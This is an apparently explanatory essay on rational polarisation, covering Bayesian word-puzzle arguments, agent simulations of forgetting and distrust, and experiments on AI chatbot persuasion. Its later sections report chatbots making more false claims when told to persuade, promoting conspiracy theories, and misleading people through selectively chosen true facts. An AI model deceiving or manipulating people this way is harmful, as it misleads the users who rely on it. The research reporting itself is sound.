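Dorst's main example is a word puzzle. The letters P-A-ET can become "planet", but nothing fits P-G-ER. Haley has seven seconds to look at a puzzle. It has a solution if a fair coin landed heads and none if it landed tails. If she finds a word, she knows the coin landed heads. If she doesn't, there may be no word, or she may have missed an obvious one. Suppose she finds a word in half of the puzzles that have one. The table compares the standard Bayesian answer with Dorst's.

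| | Chance | Standard belief in heads | Dorst's belief in heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no word | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| There is a word, but she misses it | 25% | 33% | 67% |
| She finds a word | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | 50% | 58% |

Under the standard answer, Haley should respond to every failed search in the same way. On Dorst's account, a puzzle with a solution tends to look "word-like", and she should respond to this hint even though she can't be certain she has noticed it. Her confidence that there is a word is then never less accurate than the standard answer and sometimes more accurate. But she can expect that confidence to rise, because evidence that there is a word is easier to recognise than evidence that there isn't.

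Over a long series of puzzles, this slight drift can become a firm conviction. After 100 puzzles with typical results, Haley will be about 97% sure that more than half the coins landed heads. Someone whose puzzles have a solution only after tails will become just as sure of the opposite. Each search improves Haley's expected accuracy about the coins at the time she does it, so she always has a reason to do the next one.

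Before she starts, Haley wouldn't want to adopt the opinion she will end up with, since she thinks there is roughly an even chance that it will be wrong. Dorst proves that if every step had to improve her expected accuracy about everything, she could expect a slight drift but could not confidently predict a large one. He therefore requires improvement only on the questions she should care about, and lets her forget the letters of each puzzle while keeping the opinion she formed. Someone who holds rationality to the stricter standard can reject this weaker requirement, and with it the argument.

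In a preregistered experiment, Dorst gave people puzzles that had a solution only if a coin had landed heads for one group, or tails for the other. After four puzzles, average confidence in heads was 57.7% in the first group and 36.3% in the second. Other participants, who drew marbles from urns instead, diverged much less. Their draws could also be strong evidence for one side or weak evidence for the other, but were never hard to interpret. This suggests that the ambiguity of the puzzle evidence contributed to the split, beyond any tendency to underreact to weak evidence. It doesn't show that the split was reasonable, because people would diverge in the same way if they underrated a failure to find a solution as evidence that there was none.

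### Should a rational person see it coming?

*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends the standard rule. Haley's impression of a puzzle, however vague, is an observation. She could decide beforehand how probable a word is given each impression she might have, and her expected belief would then stay at 50%. On this view, the ambiguity belongs in her starting beliefs. The post accepts that real people can't keep track of so many probabilities and so may drift predictably, but counts this as a failure of rationality.

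In the table above, Haley's belief is 33% only when there is no word and 67% only when she has missed one. If she knew her own belief and trusted it, she would know whether there was a word. Dorst replies that she may know what her belief is without knowing whether it is the right response to what she saw. People can be sensitive to a hint without being certain that they have received it, just as someone can be humble without knowing it. He thinks the standard rule assumes that rational people are always sure what it is rational to think, and that a failed word search shows this assumption to be false.

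A comment on the post describes a bet based on the figures in the table. A trader gives Haley 50p for a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed heads. The trader also gives her 42p now for a ticket on tails, which she will hand over after the search, when she expects to think 42p is a fair price. One of the tickets must pay, so the trader has spent 92p on a certain £1.

Haley can refuse the second sale because at the moment she thinks tails is 50% likely, which makes the ticket worth 50p. Dorst proves that no pair of offers fixed in advance, one made before the search and one after it, can guarantee her a loss. But a trader who buys a tails ticket from her after each search, at whatever price she then considers fair, will pay an average of 42p for tickets worth an average of 50p. Haley can foresee this too, so the objection still partly holds.

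### What people examine and what they notice

Dorst thinks that looking for flaws in a study works in the same way as solving a word puzzle. Someone who finds a flaw knows how to interpret the study, but someone who finds none may have missed one. Looking for flaws should therefore, on average, lower a person's confidence in the study's conclusion.

People tend to scrutinise the studies they disagree with more closely, as Taber and Lodge's students did when they spent longer on unwelcome arguments. The philosopher Thomas Kelly argued that such selective scrutiny can be reasonable, but that it justifies polarisation only if people don't realise they are being selective. Those who do realise it should expect to find more flaws on the other side and allow for that. Dorst disagrees, arguing that people are usually better at finding flaws in arguments against their own views because they have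 practised answering them. If they want to learn as much as they can from an hour's reading, the unwelcome study is often the better choice.

In his simulations, two groups started at 50% and always scrutinised whichever study they expected to improve their accuracy more. Each group was better at finding flaws in a different side's studies, so their opinions drifted apart. Someone choosing a lifelong policy would do better to scrutinise both sides equally, even though the selective choice looks best on each occasion.

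Dorst makes a related point about attention. Suppose a professor makes many comments in seminars, half of them aggressive and half insightful, with no connection between the two. His critics notice when a comment is aggressive, but otherwise they consider only whether it was insightful. They are certain that half the comments were aggressive and remain 50% confident that each of the others was, so they estimate that 75% were aggressive. His admirers overestimate his insight in the same way, even though everything that either group noticed was true.

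This kind of reasoning is less defensible if the critics know their own habits. They could then infer that any comment whose tone they hadn't noticed was not aggressive, and the error would disappear.

### Shortcuts that widen or narrow the gap

Working through every combination of possibilities takes effort. The psychologist Rebekah Gelpí and colleagues have proposed a resource-rational account of polarisation, in which people make the best use they can of limited computation. On this account, the limits can increase or reduce polarisation.

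Ann and Bob's case shows how both could happen. Suppose they can think about only one uncertain question at a time. If each relies on their best guess about the institute, Ann treats it as certainly sound and Bob treats it as certainly perverse. One favourable report then takes Ann to 86% and Bob to 14%, further apart than the 81% and 19% from the full calculation. After endless reports they would be certain of opposite answers. If they instead save effort by taking the report at face value, Ann still moves to 86%, but Bob rises to 73%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 13. They would eventually agree that the policy works, even if the institute were perverse and the policy a failure.

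### Whether people reason this way

All these arguments show that reasonable people could polarise. Dorst concludes only that real polarisation might be rational. To find out whether it is, researchers need to know what people believe about the second question, and few of the classic experiments measured those beliefs.

Jern and colleagues tried to control those beliefs with an invented medical case. They showed 417 people a chart of how common four diseases were, two in each of two classes. The chart made one class more likely than the other. Participants said which class they thought a patient's disease belonged to, saw two contradictory test results, and answered again. In one condition, the results pointed to the most common disease in the likelier class and a very rare one in the other. Since both results couldn't be right, the sensible response was to dismiss the one for the rare disease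 and become more confident in the likelier class. In another condition, the results pointed to a different pair of diseases, and the sensible response was to become less confident. In a third, the results indicated only the two classes, not specific diseases, and should have cancelled out.

Some participants also had to say which test was more likely to be accurate. Of these, 43% became more confident when the evidence should have strengthened their belief, compared with 22% when the results should have cancelled out. When the evidence should have weakened their belief, 63% became less confident, compared with 39% when the results should have cancelled out. Among the other participants, the most common response to evidence that should have strengthened their belief was to become less confident. So people's starting beliefs influenced their reactions in the way Bayes' rule requires, but many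 individuals did not follow the rule.

In the experiments with comparison groups, opponents usually changed their views in parallel, which leaves less polarisation for these models to explain. The opponents presumably agreed, at least roughly, about which way the evidence pointed. The divided response to Donald Trump's endorsement of a vaccine looks more like Ann and Bob's disagreement about the institute.

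A Bayesian explanation is ruled out if someone would become more confident in a belief whatever the evidence turned out to be. Jern and colleagues give the example of a gambler who becomes surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether the ball lands on red, black or green. Ann can therefore reasonably become more confident in the policy after a favourable report only if an unfavourable one would have made her less confident. Given their starting beliefs, an unfavourable report should lower Ann's confidence from 60% to 35% and raise Bob's from 40% to 65%. An experimenter could test this by showing people like Ann one of the two reports at random.

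## Groups that pool evidence with limited memory

If twelve jurors each forget half of the testimony at random, the chance that all of them forget a given item is about one in 4,000. A jury can therefore remember far more than any of its members, and discussion can restore most of what each juror has forgotten. But this assumes that jurors forget at random and that they believe one another. Philosophers have used computer simulations to study what happens when one of these assumptions fails.

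### Sharing reasons and forgetting them

In *Rational social and political polarization*, Singer, Bramson and colleagues (2018) simulated groups of 50 agents deciding a question such as whether a defendant is guilty. Each reason supports one side with a fixed strength. For example, an agent with three reasons of strength 2 and one of strength 0.5 for guilt, and one of strength 3.5 for innocence, believes in guilt with strength 3. Each world contained 500 reasons, of which an agent could remember only seven. Most of the reasons were weak, and each was randomly assigned to a side.

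Each step of the discussion worked like this:

1. A randomly chosen agent told the whole group one of its reasons, also chosen at random.
2. Every agent that did not already have this reason added it to its memory.
3. Any agent that now had eight reasons forgot one.

In a second version, every agent also received a random reason from outside the group at each step, like a juror who notices something new about the murder weapon. In both versions, all the agents heard everything anyone said and agreed on how strong each reason was.

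The table shows how many steps groups took, on average, before all their members had the same reasons.

| What an agent forgets | Discussion only | Discussion and outside reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unlimited memory) | more than 61,000 | about 370 |
| A random reason | about 3,600 | never, but no camps form |
| Its weakest reason | about 800 | 140 |
| Its weakest reason against its overall view | almost never | never |

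Agents with unlimited memory always end up agreeing, because they eventually collect every reason that anyone has. Agents that forget their weakest reasons agree sooner, because they all keep the same strong ones. But they may agree on the wrong answer. By a rough calculation, the seven strongest of 500 such reasons favour the same side as the full set only about 65% of the time.

Singer and colleagues use the term "coherence-minded" for agents that follow the last rule in the table. These agents add up all eight reasons, including the new one, and then forget the weakest reason against the view that the total supports. They forget a reason for that view only if they have none against it. In 1,000 discussions without outside reasons, only 45 groups reached a common view. The rest split into two camps, and the agents in each camp came to hold the same reasons.

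Outside reasons made the split worse. None of 1,000 groups agreed, and after 200 steps the average beliefs of the two camps were about 60 units of strength apart, compared with 35 without outside reasons. Each camp had more chances to find strong reasons for its own side and kept forgetting the others. A larger memory helped, but when agents could remember 50 out of 100 reasons, 68% of groups still split without outside reasons and 82% with them.

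### Is it rational to forget the other side's reasons?

Singer and colleagues argue that the coherence-minded rule is rational for someone with a limited memory, so rational people can polarise. They describe Ada, who can remember only four reasons. She has reasons of strength 6 and 7 for a claim and of strength 6 and 8 against it, so she thinks the claim is false. She then learns a reason of strength 5 for the claim, and the total now favours it by 18 to 14. If she forgets her weakest reason, which is the one she just learned, she will go back to thinking the claim is false. She can foresee that this would leave her wrong and with less evidence than she has now. Under the coherence-minded rule, she instead forgets the opposing reason of strength 6 and stays on the side that all five reasons support.

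However, she becomes too confident, because the remaining reasons favour the claim by 10 (18 to 8), while all her evidence together favoured it by 4.

A second argument concerns misleading evidence. If you have good reason to think Bob is innocent and then learn that his fingerprints are on the murder weapon, you have to either regard the fingerprints as misleading or change your mind about Bob. If you must forget something, it seems sensible to forget what you think is misleading.

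Singer and colleagues distinguish their agents from people who dismiss unwelcome evidence as soon as they hear it. A coherence-minded agent gives a new reason its full weight before deciding what to forget, so a single reason can change its mind if it is strong enough.

The strongest objection is that weak reasons can't accumulate in the same way, so the order in which people hear the evidence can decide what they believe. Suppose a juror can remember three reasons. The case contains three reasons for guilt, each of strength 3, and three for innocence, of strength 5, 4 and 4. Together they favour innocence by 13 to 9. Suppose she hears the reasons for guilt first, which total 9. The first reason for innocence has a strength of only 5, so she still thinks the defendant is guilty and forgets that reason. The same happens with the other two. She ends up believing in guilt with strength 9, and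 hearing the same reasons again won't change her mind.

A juror who heard the reasons for innocence first would favour the opposite verdict just as firmly. Jurors who forgot their weakest reasons would remember the 5 and the two 4s whichever side they heard first, and would correctly favour innocence.

Each step of the coherence-minded rule looks sensible when the juror takes it, but together the steps let chance timing determine the verdict. She also treats what she remembers as if it were all the evidence, as did the salesman who mostly remembered his successes.

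Singer and colleagues accept that the rule can be too extreme, since an agent may forget an opposing reason of strength 6 to make room for a supporting one of strength 0.5. They tested two milder rules. Under the first, agents favoured their own side only if their belief was already fairly strong, and 68% of groups still polarised without outside reasons and 88% with them. Under the second, agents counted reasons for their own side as twice as strong when choosing what to forget, and the figures were 49% and 84%. So polarisation doesn't depend on the extreme version of the rule, but these results don't resolve the objection about timing.

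Ada's difficulty arises partly because agents in the model have to work out their beliefs again from the reasons they still remember. A real juror could keep her conclusion after forgetting the reasons for it, as voters did after forgetting candidates' policies. But then she couldn't tell whether a reason she heard was new, and she might count it twice.

### What a forgetful group loses

In *Don't forget forgetting*, Singer, Bramson and colleagues (2019) measured how often agents reached the right answer, the one that all the available information supported. In this version, agents shared pieces of information that could combine into arguments. For example, one agent might supply "if he wore blue, he is innocent" and another "he wore blue".

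Averaged over many settings, 57% of agents that forgot at random had the right answer after 1,000 steps of random sharing, compared with about 68% of coherence-minded agents and 72% of agents that forgot whatever affected their beliefs least. The coherence-minded rule is much better than forgetting at random, but it leads to somewhat less accuracy, and less agreement, than forgetting the least influential evidence. Singer and colleagues caution that the best rule for a group may not be the best rule for each of its members.

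Since the 1980s, psychologists have found that groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows, and many have advised people to speak up when they know something the others don't. The simulations support this advice for agents with unlimited memory. In one setting, 88% had the right answer after 1,000 steps if they shared whatever was most informative, compared with 63% if they shared whatever best supported their own view. Among agents that could remember only ten items and forgot at random, the choice of what to share mattered by less than 6 percentage points, and sharing whatever best supported their own view worked best.

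Over time, how agents forgot became more important than how they shared. After ten steps, sharing explained about three times as much of the variation in accuracy as forgetting did. After 1,000 steps, forgetting explained 79 times as much as sharing, although both explained only a tiny part of the total variation. An agent who withholds a clue can still share it later, but nobody can share a clue that everyone has forgotten. Even a widely known clue can be lost if all the agents use the same rule and forget it together. Sharing therefore makes up for individual forgetting only while somebody still remembers the evidence and the others retain it when they hear it.

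### Distrusting people who disagree

People with perfect memories can also fail to agree if they don't trust one another's evidence. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) give the example of Lyme disease in *Scientific Polarization*. Most doctors think long courses of antibiotics don't help patients whose symptoms persist, but a minority think they do. Both sides want to help the patients and can read the same studies, but each distrusts the other's research.

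In their model, doctors choose between an old treatment, which they know works half the time, and a new one, which may be slightly better or slightly worse. In fact it is better. Doctors who think the new treatment is probably better use it and report their results to everyone. The others use the old treatment and so produce no new evidence.

If the doctors trusted all the reports equally, they would always end up agreeing, usually on the truth. But each doctor is less sure that a result is real if the doctor who reports it has different beliefs. The model therefore uses a rule for uncertain evidence that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed:

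new belief = P(H|E) × c + P(H|not E) × (1 − c)

H is the hypothesis that the new treatment is better, E is the reported result, and c is the doctor's confidence that the result is real. O'Connor and Weatherall make c depend on d, the distance between the two doctors' beliefs, and on m, which sets how quickly distrust grows with distance. With their formula for c, the rule simplifies to:

new belief = old belief + (1 − m × d) × (Bayesian belief − old belief)

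The Bayesian belief is what the doctor would believe if they fully trusted the report. Once m × d reaches 1, the doctor ignores the report completely.

Suppose Ann is 80% sure that the new treatment is better, Ben is 20% sure, and m is 1.5. They know it works either 60% or 40% of the time. Ann tries it on ten patients and seven recover, which is as strong evidence as a surplus of four red balls from the 60% urn. She becomes 95% sure. If Ben trusted her fully, he would rise to 56%, but he moves only a tenth of the way and reaches 24%. They are now 72 points apart, and Ben ignores anyone more than 67 points away. He uses only the old treatment, so he won't discover the truth for himself, and he will stay at 24% unless a run of bad results makes Ann less sure.

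In general, once the believers are nearly certain, a sceptic doesn't change his mind if his belief is no higher than 1 − 1/m. This limit is 33% when m is 1.5 and 50% when m is 2. If m is 1 or less, disagreement can't last, because no two people are ever far enough apart to ignore each other completely. But groups took two or three times as long to agree when m was 1 as they did without distrust.

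Across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, half of the groups split permanently, 40% agreed on the truth and 10% agreed on the wrong answer. They point out that these shares depend on which settings they chose. Greater distrust led to more splits and left more doctors with the false belief. In another version, doctors could become so suspicious that they moved away from what a report supported, which made beliefs even less accurate.

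O'Connor and Weatherall claim only that it is reasonable to doubt someone who seems to have been wrong before, not that this distrust is fully rational. But Ben judges Ann's data by her conclusion and never checks whether her earlier results were sound. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that a neutral group could review the evidence, or that scientists could distrust sources whose results persistently differ from most others. Some distrust is useful. Every report in their model is honest, but in a related model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, a biased researcher misleads the group less if the others can learn to discount that researcher's results.

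Agents can also split if they disagree about how much the evidence is worth. Michelini, Osorio and colleagues (2023) simulated scientists with this kind of disagreement in *Scientific Disagreements and the Diagnosticity of Evidence*, and found that groups were more likely to polarise when they shared more data.

### How unrelated opinions become linked

People who disagree about one subject often disagree about others that have little to do with it. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, by Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), extends the model of distrust to explain why. Each agent now has beliefs about two unrelated questions, and the distance between two agents combines both disagreements:

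d = √(d₁² + d₂²)

If Ann and Ben are 60 points apart on both vaccines and genetically modified crops, their distance is 0.85. With an m of 1, Ben would move 40% of the way toward the Bayesian answer if he considered only their disagreement about vaccines, but he moves 15% of the way when he considers both disagreements. Lasting disagreement also becomes possible at a lower level of distrust, when m is above about 0.71.

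Agents therefore listen to the same people on both questions, and their opinions become linked. In one set of simulations, half the agents began certain of one answer to the first question and half certain of the other. When the group also split on the second question, it divided along the same lines more often than it would have if agents had judged trust separately for each question. Which answers went together was random. The first question could also represent membership of a political party, so party members could come to share a factual belief that has nothing to do with their party's values.

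The link was strongest at moderate levels of distrust. When distrust was very high, groups tended to break into four camps, one for each combination of answers. The results also depend on how agents measure disagreement. Weatherall and O'Connor note that if agents instead trusted anyone who agreed with them on at least one subject, discussing more subjects could bring them together.

### What simulations leave open

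A simulation can show that a mechanism is enough to produce an outcome. Singer and colleagues changed only the rule for forgetting, which showed that this rule split their groups. Weatherall and O'Connor likewise showed that opinions can become linked without a shared ideology. But we can't infer from either result how often real groups split for these reasons. Forgetting and distrust both produce two stable camps, so we can't identify the cause from the existence of the camps alone.

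The two explanations predict different things about memory. If people keep disagreeing because of selective forgetting, each side should remember mainly its own reasons, and a written list of all the evidence should help them agree. If they keep disagreeing because of distrust, both sides may remember the same evidence, and the list would make little difference.

No experiment seems to have tested whether selective forgetting causes human groups to split. Mäs and Flache (2013) came close in *Differentiation without Distancing*. Their simulated agents forget whichever argument they have gone longest without hearing, regardless of which side it supports. Groups of these agents can still split if agents talk mostly to others with similar opinions, because each agent keeps hearing arguments for one side.

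Mäs and Flache then tested part of this theory on 96 people, in groups of eight, who discussed by computer where to build a leisure centre between two towns. Each person started with three arguments, two for one town and one for the other. In the first three rounds, people exchanged messages only with those who leaned the same way, and in the last four they were paired with those who leaned the other way. Mäs and Flache report that exchanging arguments could move opinions further apart, even if people had no wish to differ from their opponents.

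However, the experimenters deliberately prevented forgetting by leaving each argument on the screen once a person had received it. They also gave everyone who leaned toward the same town the same opposing argument, so in the first three rounds people could learn new arguments only for the town they already preferred. The experiment therefore supports the idea that hearing one-sided arguments can divide a group, but it doesn't test what happens when people hear both sides and remember only one.

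## Large volumes of factual claims from chatbots

In most of the experiments so far, people received very little evidence, such as a set of graphs, two short videos or one newspaper article. If they barely changed their minds, a defender of the common-sense view can reply that they needed more evidence, or that nobody had answered their particular objections. Coppock's climate sceptics, for example, hardly respond to reports because they distrust scientists. Someone who addressed that distrust might persuade them more than another hundred reports would, but few experts have time to argue with every sceptic.

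Researchers can now test this reply with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A chatbot can respond within seconds to someone's reasons for a belief with dozens of factual claims chosen to fit those reasons, though some of the claims may be false.

### Conversations about politics

In December 2025 *Science* published the largest study of this kind, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. It reports three experiments in the United Kingdom, covering 19 models and 707 political issues. There were 76,977 participants, or 42,357 individuals, since some people took part more than once. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to change their minds, and then rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control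 group had no persuasive conversation.

The average conversation moved people 9.4 points toward the model's side. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved readers 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved people about 3 points more than that. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found no clear advantage for interactive or personalised messages over a generic one, but their study was smaller.

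A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. Hackenburg and colleagues measured this only for GPT-4o, and only among people who answered both surveys. Coppock estimates that a similar share of the effect of ordinary messages remains after ten days, so the effect of these conversations may last somewhat longer.

### What made some chatbots more persuasive

The researchers varied the models, their instructions and their post-training, which is any training after a model has learned from its main body of text. The table shows how many points each change added.

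| Change | Extra persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the main training | +1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 |
| Picking the most promising of several replies, in freely available models | +2.3 |
| The same method, in companies' own models | +0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | +2.3 |
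| Giving the model personal information about the participant | +0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would persuade a person most, and used it to pick replies. Picking replies this way made a small model that anyone can download about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

The researchers randomly assigned one of eight versions of the instructions. Asking for facts and evidence worked best. Two techniques that political campaigners use did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive: moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views at length. Storytelling also did worse than facts, but this comparison uses opinions measured right after the conversation. In the review experiment, stories overtook statistics only after people had had a day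 to forget.

To find out why facts worked, the researchers measured information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. They had GPT-4o pick out the claims, and its counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.87). The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion between the experimental conditions, and for 75% among models that companies had already post-trained.

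These percentages are correlational. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so we know that asking for facts made the models more persuasive, but not that the number of claims was the reason. The same instructions may also have made the replies longer, more confident or more relevant. The results for picking replies suggest that something else mattered too. In the freely available models, that method added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.3 points per claim would explain about a third of a point, but persuasion rose by 2.3 points.

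### More persuasive and less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues then used a model with web search to check all 466,769 claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of human fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. But accuracy tended to fall where persuasion rose. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the same instructions to use facts, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 82% to 72% in one experiment and from 70% to 56% in another. The newer GPT-4o was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older version.

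The researchers estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, instructions and training.

| | Average conversation | Most persuasive conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Change among people who had disagreed | 15.2 points | 26.1 points |
| Checkable claims | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

This is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one. Twenty-two claims in nine minutes would be one about every 24 seconds, which leaves no time to look each one up.

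The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, conversations with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. The false claims may appear because a model that has to produce 25 facts runs out of accurate ones.

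### Three elections

In the same week, *Nature* published a companion study, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues' *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). Before the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, people talked with a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates. They knew it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025). In Canada and Poland, some of the chatbots had instructions to avoid facts and evidence. The table shows the difference in preference, after the conversations, between people who talked with one candidate's chatbot and people who talked with the other's, on a scale from 0 (certain to prefer one candidate) to 100 (certain to prefer the other).

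| | Participants | Gap with facts | Gap without facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 points | not tested |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 points | 4.2 points |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 points | 2.2 points |

Each gap combines the effects of two opposing chatbots, so one chatbot moved people by about half as much on average. The last column is some of the best causal evidence that factual claims matter, because people were randomly assigned to chatbots without them. In Canada, supporters of both candidates responded by similar amounts, which is consistent with parallel updating.

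People changed their views more on a less familiar question. In Massachusetts, the researchers asked 500 people about a ballot proposal to legalise some psychedelic drugs. A chatbot that argued for the proposal raised support among the strongest opponents by 15 points compared with a control group, and one that argued against it lowered support among the strongest supporters by 6 points.

The evidence that these effects last is weaker than it first appears. More than a month after the American conversations, people had kept about a third of their initial change. But this figure is a correlation between two changes in the same person, and something other than the chatbot could have caused both. When Lin and colleagues compared people who had talked to the pro-Trump and pro-Harris chatbots, the gap in preference was about a quarter of its original size and could easily have been due to chance,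 though they note that a sample of this size would often miss a small effect. Remembering the conversation made no significant difference to how much of the change people kept, which fits the earlier finding that voters keep an impression of a candidate after forgetting the reasons for it.

In all three countries, the chatbots that supported the more right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to stick to facts. An AI system assigned the accuracy scores and sometimes marked down opinions as well as errors, so the scores call for some caution. It gave 0 out of 100 to a passage praising Kamala Harris's transparency, mainly on the grounds that it was subjective and one-sided.

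In their commentary on both studies, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) compare these results with political advertising, which realistic estimates suggest shifts votes by less than one percentage point. They add that outside an experiment people can ignore a chatbot, and that many other messages compete for their attention.

### Conspiracy theories

An earlier study suggested that tailored evidence could change even beliefs thought to resist it. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to their own reasons for believing it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. It appeared even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs, and belief in unrelated conspiracy theories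 also fell.

Many psychologists had thought that belief in conspiracy theories meets emotional needs, so facts would hardly affect it. The result better fits Kunda's account, in which people need a plausible excuse to keep a belief they like. An opponent who can answer each excuse should then eventually make the belief hard to keep.

Several follow-ups tested whether the facts were responsible. *Just the facts* (2025) reported an experiment in which 1,297 people had one of eight versions of the conversation. The effect persisted despite most of the changes, and the researchers later described relevant facts and evidence as the key ingredient. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations also worked on people who thought they were talking to a human expert. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) concluded that chatbots reduce conspiracy beliefs about health despite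 being recognisable as AI, not because of it. The source still matters somewhat, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that chatbots are less persuasive if they seem politically biased.

But facts alone may do little to change beliefs. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied Americans who suspected a conspiracy behind the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 or the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Within days of each event, some discussed it with a chatbot, some read a list of the known facts and others talked to a chatbot about something else. The conversations about the event lowered belief in a conspiracy by about 7 points out of 100 compared with the unrelated ones. The list lowered it by only about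 1 point.

When people talked with the chatbot about the man who shot at Trump, almost nothing was known about him. The chatbot relied less on evidence than it did with older conspiracy theories, and more on questions and advice to wait until more was known. These conversations worked about as well as those about Kirk's killer, for which more facts were available. So part of the effect seems to come from helping people reconsider what they already know.

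The later effects were mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a gunman hid at one of Trump's properties and was later charged with attempted assassination. People who had discussed the first attempt with the chatbot were less likely than the others to think the truth about the second would stay hidden. But people who had discussed Kirk's death were no less suspicious about a later mass shooting in Michigan.

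### Raising false beliefs

If people respond to evidence because it looks convincing, a chatbot should be able to promote a conspiracy theory by the same method. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and was randomly assigned a chatbot that argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The table shows the results of the first three experiments, which used versions of GPT-4o.

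| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% | 12% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% | 5% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% | 4% |

In the first two experiments, the chatbot was allowed to lie, and it raised belief in the theories about as much as it lowered it. But very large changes were more common toward the truth than away from it. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one.

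A fourth experiment used newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by between 16 and 23 points when they were instructed to promote a theory. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. The participants also wrote social media posts about their theory before and after the conversation. Hearing the case against it made people much less willing to post in its favour. Hearing the case for it made them only slightly more willing, if at all, so people may be more careful about what they repeat than about what they believe.

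After the chatbot promoted a theory, the researchers told people that it had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell to about 6 points below its starting level. This is encouraging, but the correction came within minutes. Someone who talks to such a chatbot at home may not hear a correction for months, or at all.

### True claims, unfairly chosen

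Telling the chatbot to use only accurate claims made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but hardly changed its effectiveness at arguing against them. This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers ran the experiments separately instead of randomly assigning people to one version or the other. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the chatbot failed to argue for the theory. It often ended up arguing against the theory once it started to set out the facts.

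Accurate claims could still mislead people. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, standard GPT-4o raised belief in the theory by 11.5 points, almost exactly its overall average. This is a correlation, since nobody assigned conversations to be more or less accurate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that the chatbot emphasised suggestive facts and left out the context that would have explained them. Checking each claim in such a conversation might therefore reveal no errors.

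The urn example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the urn is mostly blue, and a hundred draws produce 40 red balls and 60 blue. A chatbot instructed to argue for red truthfully reports 25 of the red balls to Ann. If she starts at even odds and treats them as random draws, she will put the odds at about 25,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong urn. If she knew how the chatbot had chosen them, her odds would barely change, because either urn would almost always produce at least 25 red balls in a hundred draws.

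Twenty-five balls picked at random would typically include 10 red and 15 blue, which would justify odds of about 8 to 1 in favour of the right urn. More claims therefore make people more accurate only if the claims are true and the selection is fair. When the selection is unfair, more claims make people less accurate. If the chatbot told Ann about all 40 red balls, her odds in favour of the wrong urn would rise to about 11 million to 1.
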